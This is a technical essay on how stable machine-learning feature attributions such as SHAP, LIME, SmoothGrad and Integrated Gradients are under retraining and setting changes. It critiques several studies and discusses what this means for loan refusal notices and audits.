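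The survey scored all 20 models for each dataset on the same rows. In the breast-cancer experiment by Caraker's group, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37 to 23 percent. The group attributes the fall to the shared test set, but the models also shared training data, which may explain part of it.

Highly correlated features can still have a stable order. In a dataset of 32,581 LendingClub loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, and their order was stable. The order was also stable for the other two correlated pairs in the dataset.

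All these figures are for global rankings, but a refusal notice depends on local scores. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on the model. That share includes applicants whose main reason differed for only one of the 25 models, so two randomly chosen models would disagree less often.

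They also argue that local rankings are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones, but this isn't always true. Suppose income has by far the highest score for half the applicants and savings for the other half. The two global scores are then nearly tied, so retraining can easily swap them even though no applicant's ranking changes. A lender should therefore measure the flip rate on individual applicants' scores.

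### How uneven are the scores in boosted trees?

Caraker and colleagues also predict how unequal the scores of two interchangeable features will be in a single boosted-tree model. Suppose the first of $T$ trees splits on $x_j$. Once $x_j$ is known, only a share $1-\rho^2$ of the variance of $x_k$ remains. They therefore assume that the model splits $T/(2-\rho^2)$ times on $x_j$ and $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$ times on each other feature in the group. If scores are proportional to the number of splits, the ratio between them is

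$$\frac{I_j}{I_k} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

which grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. To test this, they trained models of 100 trees on 2,000 simulated rows, with ten features in two groups of five, and counted the splits.

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
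| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

At $\rho = 0.95$ the measured ratios are between 1.3 and 2.6, far below the predicted 10.26. The experiment used a learning rate of 1, which should have raised the ratios towards the prediction, because large steps increase the advantage of the feature picked first. With trees of depth 10, the ratio is already above 2 at $\rho = 0.3$, so most of the imbalance there has little to do with correlation.

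For trees with a single split, Caraker's group corrects the formula to $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$ with $\alpha \approx 2/\pi$. A split at the median reduces a normally distributed feature to two values, $\pm\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which keep $2/\pi$ (about 64 percent) of its variance. The corrected ratio at $\rho = 0.95$ is 2.35, close to the measured 2.16. But the corrected formula reaches only about 2.75 at $\rho = 1$, so the claim that the ratio grows without limit no longer holds.

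Other assumptions behind the formula are doubtful. With single-split trees, the assumed split counts add up to $T$ only when a group has two features, but the groups in the experiment had five. On the breast-cancer data, the SHAP score per split varied between features by about 35 percent for single-split trees and 66 percent for trees of depth 6. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of trees, but Caraker and colleagues found in their other study that credit becomes more concentrated as a model gains trees.

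The main theorem still holds, because a reversal of any size is enough. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a serious reversal from a trivial one. In a large random forest, two interchangeable features should have nearly equal scores, but either is equally likely to rank first. Lasso may give all the importance to one of them and none to the other. The theorem applies equally to both cases, but only with lasso would the scores themselves mislead a reader.

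### Does conditional SHAP avoid the problem?

Conditional removal makes attributions steadier when correlated features can replace each other, but Caraker and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies if the features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. Swapping a model's two inputs then gives an equally good model in which their global conditional scores are also swapped.

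The argument is correct for global scores, but it doesn't apply to every individual. When an applicant's two values differ, the order of the conditional scores depends mainly on those values. An example is an applicant with $x_1 = 1.2$ and $x_2 = 1.0$, where the two features have a correlation of 0.99.

| Model | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $f = x_1$ | (1.2, 0) | (0.705, 0.495) |
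| $f = x_2$ | (0, 1.0) | (0.594, 0.406) |

The marginal scores reverse, but the conditional scores put $x_1$ first in both models. Conditional removal therefore does help many applicants.

The experiments on this question are hard to interpret. Caraker's group simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and varied the difference between their effects. In one experiment, the flip rate was 48 percent at a difference of 0.2 and reached zero only at 1.0. In a finer sweep, it was zero at 0.2. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. It concludes from the first experiment that one effect must be nearly twice the other before the ranking is stable, and from the second that a difference of 0.2 is enough.

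The researchers also used the SHAP software's "interventional" mode, which they warn isn't true conditional SHAP. It is a form of marginal removal, so the experiments provide no evidence about conditional removal.

### Ties, partial orders and explaining one model

Caraker and colleagues prefer to give up completeness. Their method, DASH, averages the scores over many retrained models and reports interchangeable features as tied. But averages over a limited number of models are almost never exactly equal, so the user needs a rule for declaring a tie. They suggest calculating

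$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\bar D$ is one feature's average lead over $M$ models and $s$ is the standard deviation of the lead, and reporting a tie if $Z$ is below 1.96.

This rule tests whether the average lead differs from zero, not whether the models agree. For worst perimeter and worst area, with a lead of 0.15 standard deviations, $Z$ would be about 0.75 with 25 models and 2.1 with 200. With 200 models, the rule would therefore rank the two features instead of treating them as tied, even though the flip rate is still 49 percent. According to the paper, the minority share is at most about 2.5 percent once $Z$ reaches 1.96, but its own formula, $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, gives 35 percent at that point with 25 models. A lender that relied on this threshold would report many feature rankings that the next model could easily reverse.

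A better rule would be to declare a tie whenever the minority share exceeds a chosen level, such as 10 percent. However, the features can't always be sorted into levels with tied features on the same level. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ in 85 percent of models, $b$ beats $c$ in 85 percent, and $a$ beats $c$ in 95 percent. Then $a$ ties with $b$ and $b$ ties with $c$, which would put all three on the same level, but $a$ ranks above $c$.

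A partial order can leave some pairs of features unordered without treating them as equal. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) proposed putting one feature above another only if every near-optimal model does so. This keeps the order consistent, because if every model ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, every model also ranks $a$ above $c$. A majority vote doesn't guarantee this consistency. If three models rank the features $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$, two of the three rank $a$ above $b$, two rank $b$ above $c$, and two rank $c$ above $a$.

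Laberge's team, for example, trained five neural networks on simulated data where $x_1$ and $x_2$ were exactly interchangeable, then explained a prediction for an input where both had the same value. Four networks gave $x_2$ the higher score, while the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, gave it to $x_1$. Averaging the attributions put $x_2$ ahead by 4.65 to 3.90, although nothing in the data distinguished the two features. The partial order did not rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ against each other, but it placed both above $x_3$ because all five networks did. It excluded $x_4$, which had no real effect, because the sign of its score differed between networks.

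Checking only a few trained models can overstate agreement. If $p = 0.99$, 25 independent models all agree 78 percent of the time, but 200 all agree only 13 percent. For linear and additive models, Laberge and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the exact range of each difference in scores over all near-optimal models. With two features, this gives the square-root formula above. If the best-fitting weights are 1 and 0.5, the two scores of an applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ differ by 0.5. At $\rho = 0.99$, models that reverse the order enter the near-optimal set once we allow an extra error of 0.00125. Without correlation, we would have to allow 0.125, a hundred times as much.

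The user still has to choose how much extra error to allow. A larger allowance admits more models and leaves fewer feature orderings that they all agree on. Laberge's team plots the share of possible statements that survive at each allowance and looks for a bend in the curve. For an additive model of house prices, they chose an allowance that they describe as 200 dollars and consider negligible. But predictions for the cheapest house, which sold for about 52,000 dollars, ranged from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars across the models it admitted. Models with similar average errors can treat a single house very differently, so some of their disagreement about its explanation is legitimate. The team had removed highly correlated features beforehand, so this example doesn't show how much of a ranking would survive with those features included.

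A partial order may leave some pairs of features unranked, but it won't contradict an average over models from the same set, because averaging preserves any order on which all the models agree. If a notice has room for two reasons, it may be enough to know that two features rank above all the others, even if their own order is unsettled. If three features share the top without an agreed order, the lender still needs another way to choose among them.

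The third option is to explain one model and give up stability, as a refusal notice must. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender whose models alternate between income and debt-to-income ratio should list both as joint reasons, calling this "stable, honest, and compliant." But the model that refused the applicant may have used only income. The notice would then list debt-to-income ratio as a reason even though it played no part in the decision.

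They make a similar claim about fairness audits. They argue that if a stand-in for a protected characteristic is interchangeable with a harmless feature, an audit of a single model will flag the stand-in about half the time, so its conclusion depends on chance. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about a lender's training procedure from one model. But whether the deployed model relies on the stand-in doesn't depend on what another seed would have produced. An auditor asking only about that model still may not get a reliable answer from the attribution, as a separate impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows.

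## Tuning for stability and what it costs

An explanation method that always listed an applicant's features in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable. Retraining the model or changing a setting would never alter the list, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. A milder version is harder to notice. Suppose a method replaces each attribution $a$ with $0.1a + 0.9c$, where $c$ is a fixed list of scores that doesn't depend on the model or the applicant. The L2 distance between any two attributions falls by 90 percent, and the top features are usually those of $c$. Tuning for stability alone favours methods like this, so tuning needs a second target, usually faithfulness (agreement with what the particular model computes).

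### What smoothing guarantees

SmoothGrad resists fine ripples in a model because Gaussian noise has a convenient property. Integration by parts turns the average slope into an average of outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\nabla f(x+\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

Two models with similar outputs must therefore have similar smoothed gradients. Let $\lVert f-g\rVert_\infty$ be the largest difference between the outputs of models $f$ and $g$ on any input. In the direction of a unit vector $u$, their exact SmoothGrad attributions differ by at most

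$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|u\cdot\varepsilon|\big]\,\lVert f-g\rVert_\infty = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\lVert f-g\rVert_\infty}{\sigma}$$

because $u\cdot\varepsilon$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. This holds in every direction, so it also limits the L2 distance between the whole attributions, however many features there are. If the outputs differ by at most 0.01 and the noise level is 0.15, the attributions differ by at most about 0.053.

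The guarantee covers the exact average, and an estimate from 50 samples can be far from it. It also requires the two models to agree on noisy inputs that were in neither model's training data.

The same formula shows the drawback of increasing $\sigma$. A model whose output lies between 0 and 1 differs from the constant ½ by at most ½, and a constant has zero gradient. The model's SmoothGrad attribution therefore has length at most about $0.4/\sigma$, so the explanation of every such model tends to zero as $\sigma$ grows.

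Rescaling the scores would hide the shrinkage but wouldn't restore the lost detail. Suppose the probability of approval rises steeply around $x = 0$, as $f(x) = \Phi(x/0.1)$, and compare an applicant at $x = 0$ with one at $x = 1$. With $\sigma = 0.15$ their scores are 2.2 and practically zero, which is reasonable because a small change in $x$ matters only to the first applicant. With $\sigma = 5$ the scores are 0.080 and 0.078, so the explanation describes the model's general trend and hardly depends on the applicant.

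### When smoothing makes two networks look alike

Bansal and colleagues measured this effect in real networks. The plain gradients of an ordinary ResNet-50 and its adversarially trained counterpart are quite different, with an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.239. They replaced the ordinary network's gradient with SmoothGrad maps made from 50 to 800 samples and compared these with the other network's plain gradient. The similarity rose steadily with the number of samples, by up to about 1.4 times. GuidedBackprop, which lets only positive signals flow backwards through the network, raised it to 0.377. They warn that cleaning up a map in this way can mislead people about which model they are looking at.

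Part of the increase may be harmless. At a fixed noise level, more samples bring the map closer to the exact smoothed gradient by reducing random error, which makes a map look less like any other map. Both networks classified all the test photographs correctly, so they may well respond to the same broad shapes. The two maps are also still far from identical, with an SSIM of about 0.33 (1.4 × 0.239).

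The fine detail in an ordinary network's gradient is a real property of that network. Tiny changes to the input pixels change its output, which is why adversarial attacks work on it. Adversarial training removes much of this sensitivity, so smoothing the gradient hides one of the main differences between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

That loss matters little to an engineer who wants to know which part of a photograph supports a prediction, but it removes the information needed to check a network's sensitivity to pixel noise. Comparing the maps with one from a network with random weights would help distinguish between the two explanations. If smoothing also made that network's map look more like the others, the reason couldn't be that the networks had learned similar shapes.

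### Letting LIME choose its own settings

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) built *OptiLIME* around a trade-off in LIME's kernel width. A wider kernel makes explanations more consistent across reruns with different random seeds, but the fitted linear model follows the original model less closely. The user sets a target $R^2$ for the fit, and the algorithm runs LIME at different widths to find the most stable one at that level of fit.

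The target stops the search from choosing a huge width. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) apply the method to a curve with one feature, and it selects a width of 0.296 at one point. LIME's default width is $\tfrac34\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ features, which is 0.75 here. Stadler et al. consider even 0.5 too wide for that part of the curve.

A good fit doesn't guarantee a sensible width, though. In the example of fitting a line to $x^3 - x$ around zero, where the true slope is −1, two windows have an $R^2$ of 0.7. The window from −1 to 1 gives a slope of −0.4, and the one from about −2.24 to 2.24 gives a slope of +2. The wider window would normally be the more stable choice, but its slope has the wrong sign. OptiLIME replaces one definitional setting, the width, with another, the target for $R^2$.

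*S-LIME*, by Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), leaves the kernel width unchanged and chooses the number of samples. It adds features to the explanation one at a time. At each step it tests whether a fresh sample would probably select the same feature, and it draws more samples if the evidence is too weak. It aims to make the selection repeatable, but it too protects only against changes in the random seed. Nearly tied features take many more samples to separate, and the test can never separate exactly tied ones, so the algorithm needs a limit on sampling.

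*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) addresses a different source of waste. LIME draws samples from a broad region and then gives most of them very little weight. For tabular data with ten standardised features and a kernel width of 0.5, 5,000 samples have an effective sample size of only about 30, calculated as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ are the weights. GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling distribution, so that all samples count equally. In this example, it draws each feature with a variance of 0.2 instead of 1. Without a penalty on the regression, the scores converge to the same values as LIME's, but much faster. At LIME's default width, the gain would be small because 5,000 samples already have an effective sample size of about 4,500, but the explanation is then not very local.

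Stadler and colleagues go further and choose the sample points using D-optimal design, a statistical technique that places measurements where they determine the regression coefficients most precisely. With one feature, the best design consists of two points on either side of the input. The algorithm scatters samples randomly close to these points and adds the input itself. They tested the method on 11 points of the curve with ten samples per explanation, repeating each explanation 100 times. At almost every point, the designed samples gave, on average, a smaller weighted error and a higher correlation with the model than LIME's random samples.

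This should also make reruns agree much better, since the samples hardly move between runs. But agreement is then weaker evidence of accuracy. If the model's output has a ripple wider than the jitter, all the samples on one side of the input fall on the same part of it, and every run repeats the same error. With random samples, the runs would disagree, which would reveal the problem.

These four methods remove sampling noise, but none of them reduces the change in attributions that retraining itself causes. A lender using LIME should still deal with the sampling noise first, because otherwise it can't tell how much of a change in its explanations comes from the new model.

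### Spreading out the weights in Integrated Gradients

The method in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, called ERIG, changes how Integrated Gradients divides the credit. As the path moves from the baseline to the input, the output rises or falls in small steps $df$. ERIG shares out each step with weights that depend on the squared gradient:

$$A_i = \int w_i\, df, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

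where $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at that point on the path. Among all weights with the same average squared gradient, these are the most even. The temperature $\tau$ controls how even they are. When the input changes slightly, the attribution changes partly because the output along the path changes and partly because the weights do. Raising $\tau$ lowers the bound on the second part in proportion to $1/\tau$.

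The study compares ERIG with five other methods on 11 networks and recommends $\tau = 3$. ERIG is about as accurate as the best alternative on insertion and deletion tests, and on ImageNet its maps match the outlines of objects about 28 percent better. The main result is a roughly 47-fold improvement in stability, but the study uses "stability" to mean robustness to changes in the input and didn't test retrained models.

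Much of that factor comes from smaller scores. On six ImageNet networks, the largest change in the map after 50 small random changes to the image was 31 to 200 times smaller than with the next-best method. The study also measured relative change, dividing the change in the map by the length of the map and the change to the image by the length of the image. By that measure the method was still more stable, but only by 1.4 to 13 times, and on one vision transformer the improvement fell from 31 times to 1.4. Weight decay also makes gradients look steadier by shrinking them.

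The study also measures how noisy the maps are, and ERIG keeps improving on this measure as $\tau$ rises. A completely uniform map would presumably score best. Accuracy peaks at an intermediate temperature and then declines as the weights distinguish less between features, so the accuracy tests keep the tuning from ending at a uniform map.

ERIG can also misrepresent a feature's contribution, even for simple functions. For $f = x_1 - x_2$ at $(2, 1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(2, -1)$. ERIG gives $(½, ½)$ at every temperature because both squared gradients are 1, so $x_2$ gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 0)$, ERIG again gives $(½, ½)$, although $x_2$ is at its baseline and has contributed nothing. This may matter little for a map meant to highlight an object, but a refusal notice based on such scores could list a factor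 that counted in the applicant's favour.

ERIG would also reduce the effect of some model changes on the scores. Adding the ripple $0.01\sin(10000(x_1 - x_2))$ to $f = x_1 + x_2$ moves the two Integrated Gradients scores at $(1, 1)$ by 100 in opposite directions. With $\tau = 3$, the same ripple changes ERIG's scores only from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$. The scores stay in a sensible range, but one feature still gets the whole attribution because of a ripple that hardly affects the output.

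### Tuning the model until the methods agree

A developer can choose a model that is easier to explain instead of adjusting the explanation method. *Tuning for Trustworthiness* (Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein, 2025) adds agreement between explanations to the objective used to search for a neural network's size, learning rate and other training settings. It computes attributions with Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP and DeepLIFT (a method that passes differences from a reference input back through the network), averages each method's attributions over the dataset, and measures agreement as the mean Spearman correlation between the three resulting feature rankings.

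They tried this on California house prices, with eight features and three objectives. The first objective was prediction error alone, and the second weighted error and agreement equally. The third converted error and agreement to scores between 0 and 1 and combined them.

| Objective | Agreement, validation data | Agreement, test data | Squared error, validation data | Squared error, test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
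| Error only | 0.524 | 0.826 | 0.269 | 0.266 |
| Equal weights | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.286 | 0.359 |
| Combined scores | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.267 | 0.346 |

Tuning for agreement seems to barely increase the error on the validation data, but on the test data the squared error is 30 to 35 percent higher. The typical error in predicted price rises from about 52,000 dollars to about 59,000 or 60,000. Each objective produced only one final model on one dataset, so the true increase could be quite different.

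Tuning for high agreement probably favours simple models, since a model can score well on agreement by learning less. If a model is linear and the baselines match, all three methods give the same scores. The network tuned only for error was trained for 512 epochs, while those from the other two searches were trained for 64 and 128. Among 100 configurations spread across the search space, all those with a squared error above 0.5 had an agreement of at least 0.75.

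Agreement between methods is also different from stability. The three methods could agree perfectly on today's model and on next month's, even if the feature ranking reversed between the two. Averaging signed scores over the dataset is another weakness, because positive and negative contributions cancel before the methods are compared. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein suggest that models with consistent explanations may cope better with unfamiliar data, but leave this for future work. It would be just as useful to retrain the selected models with new seeds and see whether their explanations change less.

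### Averaging over retrained models

Averaging directly addresses the instability that retraining causes. Black and colleagues train several models with different seeds and let them vote on each case. If a statistical test can't rule out that the top two labels are equally likely, the ensemble abstains. With the test at 5 percent, the ensemble returns a label other than the most common one in at most 5 percent of cases. Five models are too few, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 6.25 percent. With ten, the ensemble needs at least a nine-to-one majority to return a label.

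In the experiments, no two of these ensembles gave a test case opposite labels, but they left some cases without a decision. Ensembles of ten models abstained on at most 6 percent of cases in six of the seven datasets, and on 29 percent of applicants in the seventh, German Credit. With 20 models, the German Credit rate fell to 16.5 percent, which is still a lot of people for a lender to review by hand.

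The guarantee covers only the labels. For attributions, the researchers average the models' gradients, and this doubled agreement on their main measures on average. If each model's attribution varies independently around a common average, and two models have a correlation of $r$, then two averages of $n$ models have a correlation of

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For German Credit, where $r$ was 0.28, this predicts 0.66 with five models and 0.85 with 15. The first few models account for most of the gain. Abstaining improved agreement further on German Credit because it removed many of the applicants on whom the models differed.

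Caraker and colleagues designed their method, DASH, for boosted trees with correlated features. It trains 200 models with random settings and restricts each tree to 10 to 50 percent of the features, so that different models rely on different members of a correlated group. It discards models with clearly worse predictions, selects up to 30 that differ most in the features they use, and averages their SHAP values.

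On the breast-cancer data, the average correlation between repeated rankings rose from 0.376 for a single tuned model to 0.925 with the elaborate selection. Averaging models that differed only in their seed achieved nearly nine tenths of that improvement, reaching 0.862. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the two approaches were practically equal, at 0.977 to 0.978. A lender could reasonably start with plain seed averaging.

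The choice of which models to include also affects what the average means. Models that are given few features at a time spread credit more evenly than the lender's usual model might. The choice is therefore part of how the average is defined, and two teams that chose different models could each get a very stable ranking but disagree with each other.

Explaining one model more thoroughly doesn't have the same effect. In another simulation at a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that correlated features changed order in 18.7 percent of comparisons between single models, and in 18.8 percent when they resampled the SHAP values of one model. Averaging 25 models reduced the rate to 3.7 percent. Not ranking features with overlapping confidence intervals reduced it to 3.1 percent, but left nearly half the pairs unranked.

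### How many models are enough?

Suppose one feature leads another by $\Delta$ on average, and the lead has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across models. Over $M$ models, the average lead has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, so the average puts the features in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma)$. For this to be 5 percent, $\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma$ must be 1.645, which gives the formula from Caraker and colleagues:

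$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

| Average lead, in standard deviations | Models needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.15 | 121 |
| 0.1 | 271 |
| 0.05 | 1,084 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

If two features are truly tied, each is equally likely to rank first however many models we train and average over. Training more models only shrinks the reported gap between them.

The 5 percent is the chance that one average is wrong, so two independent averages would disagree in 9.5 percent of cases. Lowering the disagreement rate to 5 percent takes about 380 models for a lead of 0.1 standard deviations.

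Their summary recommends at least 25 models to bring the flip rate below 1 percent, but that is too few for close pairs of features. For the two breast-cancer features with a lead of 0.15 standard deviations, the flip rate was still 29.8 percent with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, although the formula gives about 120 as the number needed. They had only 50 models for this test, so every average of 50 may have used the same ones.

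Choosing $M$ in advance is also hard. Caraker and colleagues estimate $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ from a pilot run of five models, but the estimated lead has a standard error of about $0.45\sigma$. A true lead of $0.1\sigma$ could easily look like $0.55\sigma$, and the formula would give nine models instead of 271.

More seeds also can't remove the effect of the data. If new training data shift the lead with standard deviation $\sigma_d$ and a new seed shifts it with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the variance of the average lead across retraining rounds is

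$$\sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{M}$$

When the two are equal, averaging over even an unlimited number of models only halves the variance. A lender that averages over seeds each month may find that the ranking is steady within a month but changes the next.

### Putting stability into the score

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, resample the data as well. They repeatedly draw a training set from the available rows, fit a model and compute SHAP values on the rows left out. For each feature they add up the absolute SHAP values in each run and then calculate

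$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where $P_0$ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, $m$ is the median of the other totals and $s$ is the standard deviation. A feature ranks high if the models use it often, rely on it heavily and do so consistently.

They tested this on 600 simulated rows with 1,000 features, only ten of which were related to the outcome. Eight of the ten ranked in the top 12 with 1,000 runs, and the same number did with just ten runs. An ordinary SHAP ranking from a single model placed only five in the top 12, and it gave the strongest feature a score of zero, ranking it 669th. The method is a clear improvement for a laboratory choosing which genes to test next.

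The formula works less well as an explanation because it mixes how much a feature matters with how sure we are about it. Suppose feature A has a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and feature B has a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. RoSHAP scores A at 20 and B at 25, but if the totals are independent and normally distributed, A matters more than B in 84 percent of the models.

The RoSHAP score penalizes correlated features most. If every model relies on one of two interchangeable features, chosen at random, and gives it a total of 10, each feature scores $0.5 \times 10^2/5 = 10$. Feature B, with a steady total of about 5, again scores 25. Someone selecting features by this score might therefore drop both interchangeable features, even though together they matter twice as much as B in every model.

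Xiang and colleagues also prove that a feature's total approaches a normal distribution as the number of rows grows, and use this to justify running only ten models. The proof assumes that the rows contribute independently, but all the rows in a run share one model. If that model ignores a feature, the feature gets a zero in every row. This happened to one of the ten real features in 37 percent of runs. In the simulation, the normal distribution fitted the stronger features well, but their ranking was the least in doubt.

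Reporting an attribution as a range shows its size and its uncertainty separately. A tree model's Shapley values are weighted sums of the values in its leaves. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) replaces each leaf value with an interval from a statistical model that gives wider intervals to leaves with fewer training rows. With a common setting of the statistical model, three defaults among four borrowers would give an interval of 0.6 to 0.8, and 300 among 400 would give about 0.748 to 0.751. The resulting range for each Shapley value shows when a score rests on little data. It wouldn't cover retraining that changes the splits, which is how correlated features usually swap places.

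### Does the average explain the deployed model?

Suppose the deployed model is $f = x_1$, and retraining is equally likely to produce $f$ again or $g = x_2$. For an applicant with $x_1 = 1.2$ and $x_2 = 1.0$, the deployed model's Shapley values with a zero baseline are $(1.2, 0)$. The average over both models is $(0.6, 0.5)$. This average describes what the training procedure tends to learn, but gives almost half the credit to $x_2$, which had no part in this applicant's decision.

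Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this. DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged. For debugging that model, they recommend showing the average alongside the model's own SHAP values, which should carry a warning about instability. A lender can't put the average into a refusal notice if only one of the models made the decision.

It can, however, let the average make the decision. Gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values are all linear in the model's output, so with the same settings

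$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} A(f_m, x, H) = A\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m,\; x,\; H\Big)$$

Averaging the models' attributions gives exactly the attributions of a model that averages their outputs. In the example, the model $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ has Shapley values of $(0.6, 0.5)$. If the lender deploys this model, the notice is both accurate and less likely to change at the next retraining. However, the lender has to store, validate and run $M$ models instead of one, and features with nearly equal attributions can still swap ranks. The equality doesn't hold for ERIG, whose weights depend on squared gradients, or for global scores based on absolute values. The ensemble from Black's group takes a vote instead of averaging outputs, so the averaged gradients don't exactly explain its decisions.

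An average of attributions is harder to interpret when the models are of different kinds. *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) averages the attributions of a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network, each explained by a different method. It measures robustness to input changes on five tabular datasets as the average Spearman correlation between a case's attributions and those of slightly altered copies.

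The average never scored higher than the best of the three models. On the Adult dataset it scored 0.75, compared with 0.61 for the nearest-neighbour classifier, 0.89 for the forest and 0.85 for the network. On a wine dataset it scored 0.67, the same as the worst of the three, while the network scored 0.93. Averaging helps most when the errors are independent and the models share the same underlying attribution, and there was little reason to expect these models to share one. Vascotto and colleagues see the average as a cautious summary of several models. They also note that two attributions of $\nu$ and one of $-2\nu$ average to zero, which would hide a feature that all three models use.

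### When useful advice has to jump

A useful attribution cannot always be stable. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves this for changes to the input. An attribution provides recourse if it points towards a change the applicant can make to get a better decision, whenever one is within reach. For some models, even ones with a continuous output, no attribution can provide recourse and also vary continuously with the input.

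For example, suppose a lender approves loans of up to 10,000 dollars and loans of at least 30,000 dollars, but nothing in between, and applicants can change the amount they request by up to 12,000. Someone asking for 15,000 can succeed only by asking for less, so the score for loan amount must be negative. Someone asking for 25,000 can succeed only by asking for more, so the score must be positive. If the score varies continuously, it is zero for some request between 18,000 and 22,000, a range where applicants could succeed by asking for either more or less. An applicant making that request gets no direction from the score.

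SmoothGrad varies continuously with the input, so it must fail some of this lender's applicants at every noise level. The theorem doesn't imply that such failures are common. For a linear model, the same weights point the right way for every applicant.

The theorem covers changes to the input with the model fixed, so it sets no direct limit on stability, and it doesn't justify a method that gives different answers when only the random seed changes. But the same reasoning applies when the model changes and the input stays fixed. Suppose the applicant asks for 20,000 dollars and the lender initially approves loans of up to 7,000 or at least 27,000. The only approved amounts within the applicant's reach are larger. If retraining gradually raises both limits by 6,000, the only ones within reach are smaller. At some point during this change, the attribution score must either jump or pass through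 zero.

Tuning can't remove that jump without making the advice useless for some version of the model. When the limit for the smaller loan is between 8,000 and 12,000, both options are open to the applicant. A notice listing both would stay correct throughout that range, but a single score can represent only one.

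## How much tuning users accept and what that means for design

Even explanation methods that tune themselves require someone to choose a number, such as the target $R^2$ in OptiLIME or the temperature in ERIG. Whether users tolerate this depends on how much effort they will put into settings before they accept whatever the software returns. It also depends on how far the settings can move before the explanation changes, because finding a good value takes little effort if almost any reasonable one gives the same explanation.

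### Measuring how far the settings can move

A simple measure of a method's tolerance is the share of a grid of settings that keeps the top three features. Let $G$ be the grid and $H_0$ the settings the user would otherwise have chosen. Then

$$T_k(x) = \frac{\#\{H \in G : \mathrm{top}_k(A(f,x,H)) = \mathrm{top}_k(A(f,x,H_0))\}}{\#G}$$

with $k = 3$.

The loan applicant's short credit history and high card utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. If LIME fits all on/off combinations of these four features without a penalty, late payments score 3 and inquiries 2.5 at every kernel width $\sigma$. History and utilisation each score $4/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which falls from almost 4 with a narrow kernel towards 2 with a wide one. Above a width of about 1.40, they score lower than inquiries, so the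 top three features change.

Five of the ten widths on a grid from 0.25 to 2.5 keep the same top three features as the reference width of 0.5, so $T_3$ is 50 percent. For a notice with only two reasons, the share is 30 percent, because late payments move into the top two at a width of 0.95. LIME's default width for four features is 1.5, just past the point where the top three change.

$T_3$ depends on the grid and rises to 100 percent if we stop at 1.25, so a reported share means little without the grid's range and spacing. The number of features should match the number readers look at. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), all 26 practitioners from healthcare and policy said they focus on the top five to eight features, while a refusal notice may have room for only a few.

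It's best to run the approximation settings to convergence first, since otherwise sampling noise lowers the share. A high share doesn't mean an explanation is right, since a method that ignores the model would score 100 percent.

### What people do with settings

There seems to be no published count of how often people change the settings of an explanation method, so the evidence on how much tuning they accept is indirect. The closest is *Exploring the black box*, in which Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues (2025) sorted questions that programmers asked about explanation tools on three Stack Exchange forums. Troubleshooting accounted for 38 percent of the questions, and misconfiguration and usage errors formed one of the largest subtopics. But people who keep the defaults without thinking about them have no reason to post.

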